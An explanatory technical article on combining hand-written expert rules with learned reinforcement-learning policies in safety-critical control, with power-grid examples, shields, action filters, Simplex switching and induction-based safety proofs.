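# Combining hand-written expert rules with learned policies in safety-critical control

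## The control problem, the learned policy and the hand-written rule

Safety-critical control means running machinery, such as aircraft, cars, power grids and nuclear plants, whose failure can kill people, destroy property or harm the environment. Engineers have long written the controllers for such machinery by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program instead develops a controller by trying out actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusting itself towards those that earn a higher score. The resulting learned policy is a function, nearly always a neural network, that maps observations to control actions. A policy can produce an action in a fraction of a second where an exact calculation would take too long, but engineers can tell little from its numerical weights about what it will do in situations that never came up in training. Many designs therefore keep hand-written expert rules alongside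 the policy. A hybrid controller is one in which the rules and the policy together determine the action.

Control of either kind runs in a loop. Sensors measure the system, the controller computes an action from the measurements, the system responds, and the cycle repeats. The state is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determine how the system will move. For a car approaching a wall, these are its speed and its distance from the wall. An observation is the sensors' measurement of the state, which may be incomplete or wrong. Actions are the inputs the controller sets, such as brake pressure, and disturbances are the inputs it does not set, such as ice on the road. Engineers write the model as x′ = F(x, u, w), where the next state x′ depends on the present state x, the action u and the disturbance w. Real systems deviate from any such model, and *Run Time Assurance for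 Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) warns that guarantees derived from the model no longer hold when the deviation is large.

A hard constraint is a condition that must hold at every moment, such as "the car does not touch the wall". A system can meet the constraint now and still be unable to avoid violating it later. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from the wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. The constraint still holds, but to stop in time the car would have to brake at about 167 times the acceleration of gravity. With a maximum deceleration a and a distance d, the highest speed from which the car can still stop is √(2ad). The states below that speed form a safe set, which is a set of states from which some available controller can keep the system within its constraints indefinitely. The size of this set depends on the car's maximum deceleration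 as well as the position of the wall.

### A power line with a thermal limit

Current heats a power line and makes it sag. The tutorial notebook *Power Grid 101* explains that if the line sags far enough, it can touch a tree and start a fire, or it can break. Each line therefore has a thermal limit. Its loading, written ρ, is the current divided by that limit, so a line with ρ above 1 is overloaded. An automatic protection device called a relay disconnects, or "trips", a line that stays overloaded for too long.

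The line's power then moves to other lines, and physics, rather than the operator, determines how much each one takes. Suppose two identical parallel lines each have a limit of 720 amperes and carry 450. Each has a loading of 0.63, which looks safe. If lightning takes out one of them, the other has to carry about 900 amperes, a loading of 1.25, and it will trip too unless something changes. Grid operators guard against this with the N-1 standard, which requires the grid to stay secure after any single component fails. The standard serves much the same purpose as the stopping distance does for the car.

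Something close to the two-line example happened in the Balkans in June 2024, on a hot day with heavy air-conditioning load. Two 400-kilovolt lines short-circuited on overgrown trees, twelve minutes apart. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, investigated the blackout in *Grid Incident in South-East Europe on 21 June 2024* (2025). After the first short circuit, operators failed to detect that one more outage would overload other lines. The loss of the second line pushed the current on a smaller line between Kosovo and Albania to about 833 amperes, against a limit of 720, a loading of 1.16. A relay cut that line after ten seconds. A line in Montenegro tripped about two seconds later, and one between Bosnia and Montenegro some twenty seconds after that. Voltage in the region then collapsed, and Albania, Montenegro, Bosnia and Herzegovina and part of Croatia lost power.

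Cascades can be even faster. In January 2021, a switch tripped in a Croatian substation and overloaded a line in Serbia, which tripped 23 seconds later. Within another 20 seconds, the continental European grid had split in two, according to the preliminary account in ENTSO-E's *System Separation in the Continental Europe Synchronous Area on 8 January 2021* (2021).

Researchers train grid controllers on a simplified version of these rules. By default, the widely used simulator Grid2Op disconnects a line after two time steps above its limit, or at once if the line exceeds a higher threshold. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark that allows three consecutive overloaded steps of five minutes each and trips a line immediately above twice its limit. The Albanian relay had a delay of ten seconds,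 so a controller that has learned to use the benchmark's 15 minutes is relying on a feature of the simulator that real protection may not allow.

An operator who finds a line at ρ = 0.97 has roughly three options. The first is to do nothing, since demand may fall and every intervention has side effects. The second is switching, which reroutes power by opening or closing a line or by rearranging the connections inside a substation. The third is redispatch, which means telling some power stations to produce more and others less.

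Switching costs almost nothing because it uses circuit breakers that the grid already has, whereas producers want compensation for changing their output. Han, Xu and Hill (2026) point out in *Power Grid Topology Control* that changing the network's topology, the pattern of its connections, can also alter flows across the whole grid, while changes in generation act more locally. But choosing a switching action is difficult because there are so many, around 65,000 on one test grid with only 36 substations. Researchers turned to reinforcement learning because switching is so cheap and offers so many possible actions.

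### How reinforcement learning produces a policy

The designer first writes down a reward, a number that the simulator returns after each action. For a grid it might be higher when the lines have spare capacity and sharply negative when the lights go out. A policy π assigns to each state s a probability π(a|s) for every available action a. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return,

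E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and E denotes the average over everything random: the weather, the faults, the policy's own choices.

In the grid example, the network's input is a list of numbers, including the loadings, the power flows and the present topology. Its output is a probability for each switching action. At the start the weights are arbitrary, and so are the actions. The program runs the simulator for many episodes, each perhaps a simulated week, and records which actions came before high returns and which before low ones. Policy gradient methods then shift every weight slightly in the direction that makes the better actions more probable, and run the simulator again. Other methods estimate the return that each action will bring and pick the action with the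 highest estimate. With either approach, the policy causes many blackouts before it performs well, which is one reason to train in simulation. However, performance can drop when the trained policy meets conditions that the simulator did not reproduce, a problem that Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) call the reality gap in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*.

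### Why a high average says little about rare failures

A hard constraint must hold in every episode, but this procedure works only with averages. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) collects rewards from the literature, some of which give −300 for a failure and +500 for completing an episode. If we ignore discounting and the smaller rewards along the way, a policy that never fails earns 500 per episode, and one that blacks out the grid once in a thousand episodes earns an average of 499.2. If slightly better everyday line loading earns the second policy more than 0.8 extra per episode, training will prefer it despite the blackouts.

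Raising the penalty has limited effect when the failure is rare. If the failure occurs once in ten thousand episodes, most rounds of training contain no example of it, and those rounds do nothing to correct the policy's handling of it.

One learned agent in the survey by van der Sar and colleagues kept a small simulated grid running through 96.5% of one-week scenarios. That is a good research result, but the same odds on a real grid would mean nearly two failures a year. Commercial aviation has a much stricter standard. Its most serious failures must be "extremely improbable", with a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below that figure, a tester would need about three billion hours without a failure. Simulation can easily supply many hours of testing, but only with the disturbances that somebody thought to include.

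A partial remedy is to separate the constraint from the reward. *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of grid-control tasks for learning algorithms, counts overloads as a separate cost and sets a threshold that the accumulated cost should not exceed, so the designer no longer has to guess how many units of reward a blackout is worth. In the usual form of this method, however, the threshold applies to the expected cost. A limit of one overloaded step per week on average permits a policy that has none for 99 weeks and a hundred in the next, which can be a cascade. Because a limit on the average can't guarantee that every run meets the constraint, engineers usually add a rule for that purpose.

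### What expert rules look like

An expert rule is a hand-written instruction or controller that encodes what engineers or operators know. The simplest kind is a threshold. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), the controller does nothing while the highest loading on the grid stays below 0.95, and uses the learned policy only above that. Van der Sar and colleagues found expert rules in all the solutions they reviewed, many of which were entries to the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions. The thresholds for action in these solutions range from 0.6 to 1.0, and the reviewers conclude that there is "no golden rule".

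Several rules applied in order form a checklist. A typical checklist for a power grid reconnects any line that has become available, returns the substations to their original layout when the highest line loading is low (below about 0.9 in many designs), and otherwise uses the learned policy.

Other rules compute a continuous correction. The most common in industry is the PID controller, which acts on the error e, the gap between the value an engineer wants and the value the sensor reports:

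u = P·e + I·∫e dt + D·de/dt.

In a car's cruise control, the first term opens the throttle in proportion to how far the car is below its set speed. On a long hill that leaves the car a little slow, so the second term adds up the shortfall over time and opens the throttle further until the shortfall is gone. The third term responds to how fast the error is changing and damps the overshoot. P, I and D are constants, and engineers often set them by trial on the actual machine.

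The last type is the emergency manoeuvre, a fixed response to a specific danger. The American F-16 fighter carries a system that predicts collisions with the ground and, when one is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues, who describe the incident, point out that such a mechanism works the same way whether the main controller is a person or a neural network.

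### Proved rules and rules that have merely worked

The grounds for trusting these rules differ, even though the rules look alike when written down. Some can be proved safe. Hobbs and colleagues give a small example in which a mass moves along a line with position x and speed v, and both must stay between −1 and 1. The rule, a PID controller without the integral term, sets the acceleration to −x − v, which pushes the mass back towards the centre and slows it down. The proof uses the quantity V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v², which is zero when the mass rests at the centre and grows as it moves away or speeds up. Under the rule, the rate of change of V is −0.2x² − 2v². This is negative except when the mass rests at the centre, so V never increases. Every state with V ≤ 1 is within the limits on x and v, so a mass that starts in one of these states always stays within the limits.

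Control theorists call V a Lyapunov function. The argument covers every starting point in the region, which no amount of testing can do. It holds only if the motor delivers the acceleration that the rule prescribes and nothing else pushes the mass. The region also excludes some safe states, which a controller that relies on this proof has to avoid.

Most expert rules have no such backing. They are heuristics that have worked in the cases people remember. "Reconnect a line as soon as you can" is a very plausible one, since a grid is usually more robust with more lines in service, and most recent grid controllers include it. Krame Kadurha and colleagues tested this rule on its own in 764 simulated one-week scenarios. It completed 92 of them, while doing nothing completed 152. The benchmark includes a simulated opponent that disconnects lines, but only in regions where all the lines it can target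 are in service. Each reconnection could therefore open a region to attack again, and the reconnecting controller suffered 3,513 attacks, compared with 1,226 for the controller that did nothing. The intuition behind the rule may well be right for ordinary faults, but it was wrong for this opponent.

A rule that correctly protects a piece of equipment can also harm the wider system. In the 2024 blackout, the first line to trip on overcurrent had relays at both ends with different settings. One was set to trip after ten seconds above 720 amperes, to protect a measuring device in the substation. The other was set to trip only above 900 amperes, to protect the line itself. The line was carrying 833 amperes when the first relay disconnected it, and the second would have left it in service. ENTSO-E's investigators found that the protection on all three lines had functioned correctly, but they still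 called the cascade avoidable because the settings left the dispatchers no time to respond.

Adding a learned policy to such rules creates new ways to fail and perhaps new ways to recover. An engineer who wants to rely on the combination needs to know what it guarantees, whether the rule filters the policy's actions, takes over in an emergency or only determines when to consult the policy. A proof about a rule acting alone does not automatically cover a system in which a neural network acts most of the time. The engineer also needs to know how the system behaves under attack, since an opponent who learns that a controller stays idle below a loading of 0.95, or always reconnects lines at once, can plan around it. Finally, the engineer needs to know whether the combination still works when the scenario changes. Someone chose 0.95 because it gave good results on one simulated grid with one pattern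 of faults, and another grid may need a different number or a different rule.

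## Choosing how the rules and the learned policy share control

Engineers can combine expert rules with a learned policy in at least eight ways. The choice determines which component's output reaches the breakers, brakes or rudder without further checks, and how much the engineer has to know about the system, from a single threshold to a complete model. In the pseudocode below, `x` is the present state, `policy(x)` is the learned policy's action, `expert(x)` is the expert rule's action, and `predict(x, a)` is the state that a model forecasts one step after action `a`. Each procedure runs once per time step, and the controller executes the action it returns.

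### Limiting when the policy acts and what it can choose

An activation gate, the threshold rule described earlier, runs the learned policy only in stressed states. Van der Sar and colleagues trace this gate to a winning entry in the 2019 grid-control competition, and every later solution in their review uses one.

```
if highest_loading(x) < threshold:
    return do_nothing
else:
    return policy(x)
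```

The grid controller in *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) has a gate of this form, which covers transformers as well as lines. The controller in *PowRL* (Chauhan, Baranwal and Basumatary, 2022) instead simulates one step of doing nothing and calls the policy only if the predicted loading is too high. Otherwise it does nothing or, if earlier actions have changed the grid's layout, moves it back towards the original. *RL2Grid* has a version of this recovery rule that restores at most one substation per step, starting with the one that differs most from its original configuration.

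The rule determines the action below the threshold, and the policy determines it above. This requires only a measurement and a threshold, plus a simulator for the forecast version. However, nothing checks the policy's action when the grid is at risk. The gate can also open too late. In the earlier example of two parallel lines, a gate set at 0.95 would stay shut, although the loss of either line would overload the other. Even a policy that had learned to prepare for such an outage would not help, because the gate would not activate it until the line was lost.

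A mask works on the choice of action rather than the timing. It removes some actions before the policy chooses.

```
allowed = all actions a for which permitted(x, a) is true
return the action in allowed that the policy rates highest
```

Some masks are fixed lists. Chauhan and colleagues ruled out two of their policy's 208 outputs because those actions would have split the grid in two. Other masks change with the state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute the permitted actions from a formal safety specification and a simplified model of the environment. They call the result a shield.

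Their example is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open inflow valve lets in one to two litres per second, while zero to one litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening it can therefore add six litres before the controller can close it again, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. A program finds such limits by treating the problem as a game in which an opponent chooses the inflow and outflow within the stated ranges and the controller chooses the valve position. The program works out the states from which the controller can avoid a violation whatever the opponent does, and the shield permits only actions that are sure to lead to one of these states.

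The policy makes the final choice here, but only from the list of permitted actions. A bad policy may waste energy, but it can't make the tank overflow as long as the model is right. If somebody connects a second inflow pipe that the model doesn't include, the guarantee no longer holds. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues then permits every action, because their method counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller. A mask that is too strict may remove the only action that would have helped. A hand-written mask can even leave no action at all, whereas a shield computed from the game always leaves at least one. According to the survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers have applied masks mainly to problems with a finite list of actions, many of them games.

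### Correcting or overruling the policy

An action filter is a component that checks each proposed action and passes, changes or replaces it.

```
a = policy(x)
if safe(x, a):
    return a
else:
    return a safe replacement for a
```

A shield placed after the learned policy replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that this works even with a finished policy that wasn't designed for a shield. In their basic version, the replacement is an arbitrary safe action fixed in advance, which may be a poor choice. They therefore suggest that the policy rank several actions. The shield then takes the first safe one, and goes outside the ranking only if every ranked action is unsafe.

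When the action is a number, such as a braking force, the filter can use projection, which selects the safe action closest to the policy's choice. Hobbs and colleagues write this as minimising ‖u − u_des‖², where u_des is the policy's action and u must satisfy constraints that keep the system inside a safe set. In an illustrative example, a car is 0.6 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 1 metre per second. It can accelerate or brake at up to 1 metre per second squared and makes a decision every tenth of a second. The policy's action is full acceleration. By the earlier stopping formula, the car's speed v and distance d from the wall must satisfy v² ≤ 2d. The largest acceleration that preserves this condition over the next step is zero, so the filter makes the car coast.

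A tenth of a second later, the car is 0.5 metres from the wall and still moving at 1 metre per second, so v² equals 2d. Only full braking all the way to the wall can now avoid a collision, and brakes slightly weaker than the model assumes would not stop the car in time. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that most projection methods put the action on the border of the set of safe actions in this way, and it proposes a learnable margin inside the border. In the survey's benchmarks, replacing unsafe actions worked better than projecting or masking them.

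The filter determines the final action at every step, so its model has to be good enough to evaluate any action the policy might produce. If the policy is poor, the filter intervenes constantly, and the system may stay safe without doing anything useful. Alshiekh and colleagues add that the shield must stay in place after training, because the finished policy may still choose unsafe actions. If the filter is wrong, it can allow a dangerous action or spoil a good one, and no later component will catch the mistake.

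A more drastic arrangement, which control engineers call the Simplex architecture, switches control from the policy to a simpler fallback controller when the policy appears unsafe or unreliable. The takeover rule is the test that decides when to switch.

```
a = policy(x)
y = predict(x, a)
if recoverable(y):
    return a
else:
    return fallback(x)
```

Hobbs and colleagues give two ways to decide whether a state is recoverable. In the region-based version, engineers work out beforehand a safe set that the fallback can keep the system inside, and the program checks that y lies in it. In the simulation-based version, the program simulates the fallback from y for a fixed number of steps. It checks that the constraints hold throughout and that the run ends in a small set of states already known to be safe, such as a parked car or an aircraft circling in clear air. This version suits complicated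 systems for which nobody can compute a large safe set in advance, but the forecast gets less accurate as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer. For the car near the wall, the program would reject the full acceleration under either version and brake as hard as possible, whereas the projection filter would only make the car coast.

In the region-based version, the fallback needs a proof because the safe set depends on what the fallback does. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the simulation-based version can work with an unverified fallback, even a neural network. The fallback only proposes recovery manoeuvres, and the monitor accepts those that end safely in simulation. If the fallback fails to find a new one, the system follows the last manoeuvre that passed. The guarantee then depends on the simulation model and the small set of safe end states.

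The takeover rule determines when the fallback replaces the learned policy, unless a person can override it. The requirements for the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, for example, state that the pilot must be able to interrupt the manoeuvre and turn the system off. That system has only one manoeuvre, while a related system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine. If the learned policy is bad, the fallback is in control most of the time, and performance drops to the fallback's level. Even an excellent fallback doesn't help if the takeover rule fails to detect the danger.

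### Trying the rules first, or simulating the policy's proposals

In a rules-first controller, the policy acts only when no rule produces an acceptable action.

```
for each rule, in order of priority:
    a = rule(x)
    if acceptable(x, a):
        return a
return policy(x)
```

A rules-first controller resembles an activation gate, but a gate activates the policy based only on the state, while a rules-first controller does so based on the quality of the rules' answers. If a grid is stressed but has an obvious remedy, a gate would activate the policy, whereas a rules-first controller would apply a rule. Some planners for automated driving also try the rules first. The rules make the final decision in routine cases and the policy makes it in the rest, with no backup if the policy fails.

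The engineer needs a way to test whether a rule's action is acceptable, usually a simulator or a scoring formula. If the test is too lenient, a rule's mediocre action passes and the controller never consults the policy, which might have had a better one. Any mistakes the policy makes will be in cases where no rule's action passes. These cases are likely to be rare and difficult, so engineers will have little evidence of how the policy handles them.

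Grid controllers often reverse the order, with the learned policy acting first and the hand-built part handling the harder cases. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) describes a competition entry by Artelys, a company that builds decision tools for grid operators. A learned policy first looks for a switching action. If that is not enough, an optimisation program calculates a redispatch that relieves the overloaded lines while minimising cost and carbon emissions. If the result is still unsatisfactory, the program runs again from the best network layouts the policy proposed. Van der Sar and colleagues describe a 2020 entry with two learned agents, in which the second acts only if the first one's proposal does badly in simulation.

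The policy can also serve as a source of candidates, which a simulator then ranks.

```
candidates = the K actions that the policy rates highest
for each a in candidates:
    score(a) = highest_loading(predict(x, a))
return the candidate with the lowest score
```

Chauhan and colleagues report that a team in the 2020 competition used K = 5 candidate actions. The simulator and the engineer's scoring formula determine which candidate is chosen. This can correct a bad first choice by the policy if a better action is among the K candidates, but it can't find an action that the policy left out. Van der Sar and colleagues warn that a ranking based on the next step may overlook an action whose benefit comes only later. An inaccurate simulator may rank a harmful action first.

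As K, the number of actions the policy shortlists, grows, the policy contributes less. In the 2021 competition, the second-placed team simulated all 208 actions in its library whenever the grid was in danger and took the one that gave the lowest peak loading. This needs no learned policy for choosing grid actions and is feasible as long as the library is small and the simulator is fast. With 65,000 actions and a five-minute time step, the policy's shortlist becomes much more valuable.

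### Adding a correction, or choosing by estimated value

The remaining two arrangements need no model of the system. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) includes both in a comparison that combines hand-tuned controllers with reinforcement learning on four simulated tasks: regulating a set of connected water tanks, steering an aircraft around a circle, heating a glass furnace and making a robot run.

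In a bounded correction, the controller starts from the expert's action and the policy adjusts it.

```
c = clip(correction(x), -b, b)
return clip(expert(x) + c, -1, 1)
```

Here `clip` restricts a number to the stated range. If the expert's action is 0.6 and the bound b is 0.2, the executed action lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The expert determines where this range is, and the policy chooses the action within it. The method requires only a controller with a numerical output. It doesn't suit a circuit breaker, which is either open or closed and so can't be adjusted by a small correction.

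A bad correction can do only limited damage in one step, but that does not make the controller safe. An aircraft already flying close to its limits may not tolerate a further 0.2, and small errors in the same direction can add up over many steps. The bound also limits how far the learned policy can correct a bad expert. If the right action is −0.5, no correction within the band can reach it. In Berthelot and colleagues' experiments, the corrected controller matched a well-tuned expert on the water tanks from the first evaluation. On the aircraft task, where the expert was weak, the bound kept its performance well below that of the other methods that used the expert.

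A controller can also choose between the two actions according to a learned estimate of their value.

```
if Q(x, expert(x)) > Q(x, policy(x)):
    return expert(x)
else:
    return policy(x)
```

Q(x, a) is a neural network's estimate of the return that will follow action a in state x. Such an estimate may be far too high for actions that the controller has rarely tried. Berthelot and colleagues therefore designed a more cautious variant, which trains several networks and scores each action by

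Q̌ = Q_min − κ(Q_max − Q_min),

the lowest of the estimates minus a penalty for disagreement among them. During training, their controller then picks the expert's action with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Q̌_expert − Q̌_policy)/τ)),

where κ and τ are positive constants. Suppose, for illustration, that two networks estimate the expert's action at 10 and 10.5 and the policy's action at 9 and 14. On average the policy's action looks better, at 11.5 against 10.25. With κ = 1, however, the expert scores 9.5 and the policy only 4. With τ = 2, the controller uses the expert 94% of the time.

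In both variants a learned estimate determines whether the controller executes the expert's action or the policy's. The engineer needs an expert that can give an action in any state, and enough training data to make the estimates reliable. If the estimate for the policy's action is too high, the controller rejects a sound expert's action, and a proof that the expert is safe on its own doesn't protect against this error. But if the expert is bad, a good estimate lets the controller ignore it completely, which a bounded correction doesn't allow.

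### One state of the grid under four arrangements

The same rules and policy can lead to different actions, depending on how they share control. Suppose the highest line loading on a grid is 0.94 and demand is rising. The engineers have three rules: leave the grid alone when the highest loading is below 0.95, reject any action with a predicted loading above 1, and replace a rejected action with redispatch. The table shows how the policy rates five actions and what the simulator predicts for the next step. All the numbers are invented.

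| Action | Policy's probability | Predicted highest loading |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Rearrange substation A | 0.45 | 1.03 |
| Rearrange substation B | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Rearrange substation C | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| Redispatch | 0.05 | 0.93 |

With an activation gate, the loading of 0.94 is below the threshold, so the controller does nothing and the loading rises to 0.98. With a mask, the rules remove substation A and the policy takes the most probable remaining action, substation B, for a loading of 0.96. With a filter, the policy chooses substation A, the filter rejects it, and the controller executes the redispatch instead, for a loading of 0.93. If the simulator ranks the policy's top three candidates, it selects substation C, for a loading of 0.89.

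Small design changes also matter. If the gate used the forecast for taking no action, as Chauhan and colleagues' controller does, its value of 0.98 would exceed the threshold. The policy would then rearrange substation A and overload a line, with no filter to stop it. If the filter followed the policy's ranking instead of going straight to redispatch, it would choose substation B, as the mask does.

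The action with the lowest predicted loading may not be the best one, because redispatch costs money and a rearranged substation may leave the grid more exposed to the next fault. Doing nothing is free and keeps the loading within the limit if the forecast is right. But if every forecast is 0.05 too low, doing nothing or rearranging substation B would cause an overload, while redispatch or rearranging substation C would not.

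Real controllers usually combine several arrangements in layers. The winning entry in the 2021 competition, as van der Sar and colleagues describe it, used hand-written rules for quiet periods and a learned policy for overloads. An emergency module tried redispatch when switching failed, and then simulated disconnecting lines if the grid was about to collapse. The order of the layers matters. If an engineer puts the activation gate from the example before the simulator, the controller does nothing at 0.94, and the simulator never tests substation C, which would bring the loading down to 0.89.

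### Matching the arrangement to what the engineer can trust

A model is trusted if the engineer can bound its errors. A program can use a trusted model to check actions before the controller executes them, which is a strong reason to use a mask, a filter or a simulation-based switch.

Sometimes the engineer has a trusted fallback, such as a controller with a long record of recovering the system from a certain range of states, but no model good enough to predict whether an arbitrary action is safe. Switching to the fallback can still work if it happens early, while the system is well inside that range, though this reduces performance somewhat.

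If the expert rule is only an unproved heuristic, no way of sharing control gives a guarantee, so the engineer has to compare the hybrid controller with the policy and the heuristic each on its own. Letting a heuristic overrule the policy without testing it first is risky. For example, a rule that reconnected lines immediately did worse than doing nothing on one benchmark.

| Arrangement | Last word | Trusted model | Only a trusted fallback | Only an unproved heuristic |
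|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation gate | Rule below the threshold, policy above it | Add a filter after the policy | Add a switch after the policy | Suitable, after tests of the threshold |
| Mask | Policy, within the permitted list | Suitable for discrete actions | Poor fit: no basis for the list | Only for obvious exclusions |
| Filter | Filter | Suitable, with a margin for model error | Poor fit: cannot judge each action | Risky: may spoil good actions |
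| Switch to a fallback | Takeover rule | Suitable, even with an unverified fallback | Best fit, with early takeover | May help, but test it against the policy alone |
| Rules first | Rules, then the policy in unsolved cases | Use the model to test each action | Keep the fallback behind the policy as well | Suitable for routine cases |
| Simulator ranks candidates | Simulator and its scoring formula | Suitable, if the score looks far enough ahead | Poor fit: no simulator to trust | Possible with an approximate simulator |
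| Bounded correction | Policy, within the bound | Add a filter after the sum | Possible, if the fallback tolerates the added error | Suitable if the heuristic is already good |
| Choice by estimated value | Learned estimate | Add a filter after the choice | Poor fit: the estimate can bypass the fallback | Worth trying if the heuristic is weak |

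## Proving that the combination stays safe

A safety proof for a hybrid controller usually treats the learned policy as a black box. Engineers don't try to show that the neural network chooses well. They show that the rules around it never let the system reach a state that the fallback controller can't handle. The argument needs a safe set S, a fallback and three premises:

1. **Start.** The system begins in a state that belongs to S.
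2. **Recovery.** Every state in S meets the constraints, and from each of them the fallback's action leads to another state in S, whatever disturbance occurs within the stated bounds.
3. **Checking.** The controller executes the policy's action only if that action also leads to a state in S under all those disturbances. Otherwise it executes the fallback's action.

The conclusion follows by induction. The state is in S at step 0. If it is in S at step k, the controller executes either an action that passed the check or the fallback's action, and both lead to a state in S at step k + 1. The constraints therefore hold at every step. The argument doesn't depend on how the policy chose its proposal, so it also holds for an untrained network or a random number generator. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they change the policy, and that it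 gets no harder as the policy grows more complex.

The proof covers only the constraints that someone wrote down. It also does not show that the controller is useful, because the proof holds equally for a controller that rejects every proposal from the learned policy.

The premises are about a real machine, but engineers verify them on a model. The proof therefore depends on five assumptions: the model is correct, the disturbances stay within their bounds, the controller has access to the true state, the check finishes in time, and the fallback does what its designers claim.

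### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback is full braking at 6 m/s², and the controller chooses an action every 0.1 seconds. The policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s². In the next step the car would cover 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 metres and reach 20.2 m/s. Stopping from that speed would take another 20.2² / (2 × 6) = 34.0 metres. The controller can therefore allow the acceleration only if the gap exceeds about 36.0 metres. Coasting for one step before braking would require 35.3 metres, and braking immediately would require 33.3.

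If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the stopping distance from 20.2 m/s is 51.0 metres and the car needs a gap of about 53.0. A controller that still uses 6 m/s² would allow the acceleration with a gap of 36.0 metres, and the car would hit the obstacle at nearly 12 m/s (42 km/h), even though the controller carried out every check correctly.

The other assumptions matter too. The table gives one illustrative breach of each and the gap that the car would then need before accelerating.

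| Assumption | Example of a breach | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct model | The brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 6 | 53.0 m |
| Bounded disturbance | The road slopes downhill by 5%, and the model assumes it is flat | 39.2 m |
| Accurate state | The sensors report a speed 0.5 m/s too low and a gap 1 m too long | 38.8 m, as measured |
| Timely computation | The check finishes one step late, and the car accelerates for 0.2 s | 38.7 m |
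| Working fallback | The brakes take half a second to respond | 46.1 m |

Engineers can keep the proof valid by assuming the worst plausible value of each quantity. A controller designed for braking at 4 m/s² is also safe when the brakes deliver 6 m/s², but it keeps 17 metres more distance than a dry road requires. A larger margin makes the guarantee hold on more roads but restricts the policy more.

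It is hard to set a safety margin for errors in the estimated state when nobody knows how large they can be, as when a camera misses an obstacle altogether. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) add in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that some verified properties depend on physical quantities hidden from the controller, or on future behaviour, so a program can't check them while the system runs. An engineer then has to find a substitute that the sensors can measure and show that it is close enough to the original property.

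### Simplex switching, with and without a proved fallback

In the region-based version of Simplex, engineers prove the recovery premise before the system goes into service. For a system with linear dynamics and linear constraints, they can compute a suitable fallback and switching test together by solving a standard optimisation problem. But *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) notes that no such direct method exists for nonlinear systems, which include most aircraft and robots.

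In the simulation-based version, S is the set of states from which the simulated recovery succeeds. Hobbs and colleagues mention two weaknesses of this approach. First, the simulation checks only a finite number of moments, so the real trajectory could break a constraint between them. Smaller time steps or a margin around the constraints can address this. Second, the small set of safe states in which the recovery must end may have no thickness. For example, a spacecraft can circle another one indefinitely on certain orbits, but the slightest push takes it off them. The fallback should therefore steer the system back towards the final set after such a push, or the engineer should find a larger set around it.

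Mehmood and colleagues move the proof from the fallback to the check. Their black-box Simplex always keeps a stored plan, which is a list of commands whose last entry repeats forever. A plan is permanently safe if following it from the present state keeps the system within its constraints at every future step, for every allowed disturbance. One step of the controller works as follows:

1. The policy proposes a single command.
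2. A backup planner adds further commands to make a complete plan that begins with the policy's command.
3. A checker tests whether the new plan is permanently safe. If it is, the new plan replaces the stored one.
4. The controller executes the first command of the stored plan and removes it from the list, unless it is the only one left.

The induction is now on the stored plan, which is permanently safe at the start, for example because the robots are standing still and the plan keeps them there. Only another permanently safe plan can replace it. When the controller executes the first command, the rest of the plan is still permanently safe from the new state. The system therefore stays within its constraints even if the policy and the backup planner are both wrong.

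This design also relaxes the assumption about timing. If the checker runs out of time, or a controller enters an infinite loop, the system continues with the stored plan. A slow check reduces performance but not safety, provided that the part of the program that executes the stored plan never stalls. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the untrusted controllers on separate hardware so that they can't crash that part.

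A second theorem in the same paper gives three conditions that together guarantee the controller executes the policy's command at every step: each command leaves some permanently safe plan available, the planner always finds such a plan when one exists, and the checker accepts every safe plan. Real planners miss some safe plans and real checkers reject some, so the controller will sometimes overrule a safe command.

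In simulations, Mehmood and colleagues used the method to keep F-16 aircraft apart as they crossed a circle from all sides. The backup planner used neural networks that compress a drone collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, and anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. When the checker required 1,500 feet of separation, the smallest distance was 1,602 feet. Fifteen aircraft also crossed safely with the checker, with a smallest distance of 1,500.5 feet. With four aircraft in another scenario, the networks alone were safe but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. The checked version let them pass at 1,600 feet and changed their routes much less.

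Computing time is more of a concern. On a laptop, the program simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. If it simulates fifteen aircraft one after another, it can cover only about seven seconds of flight in the two seconds between the controller's decisions, but crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes. A real system of this size would need faster code or many processors in parallel.

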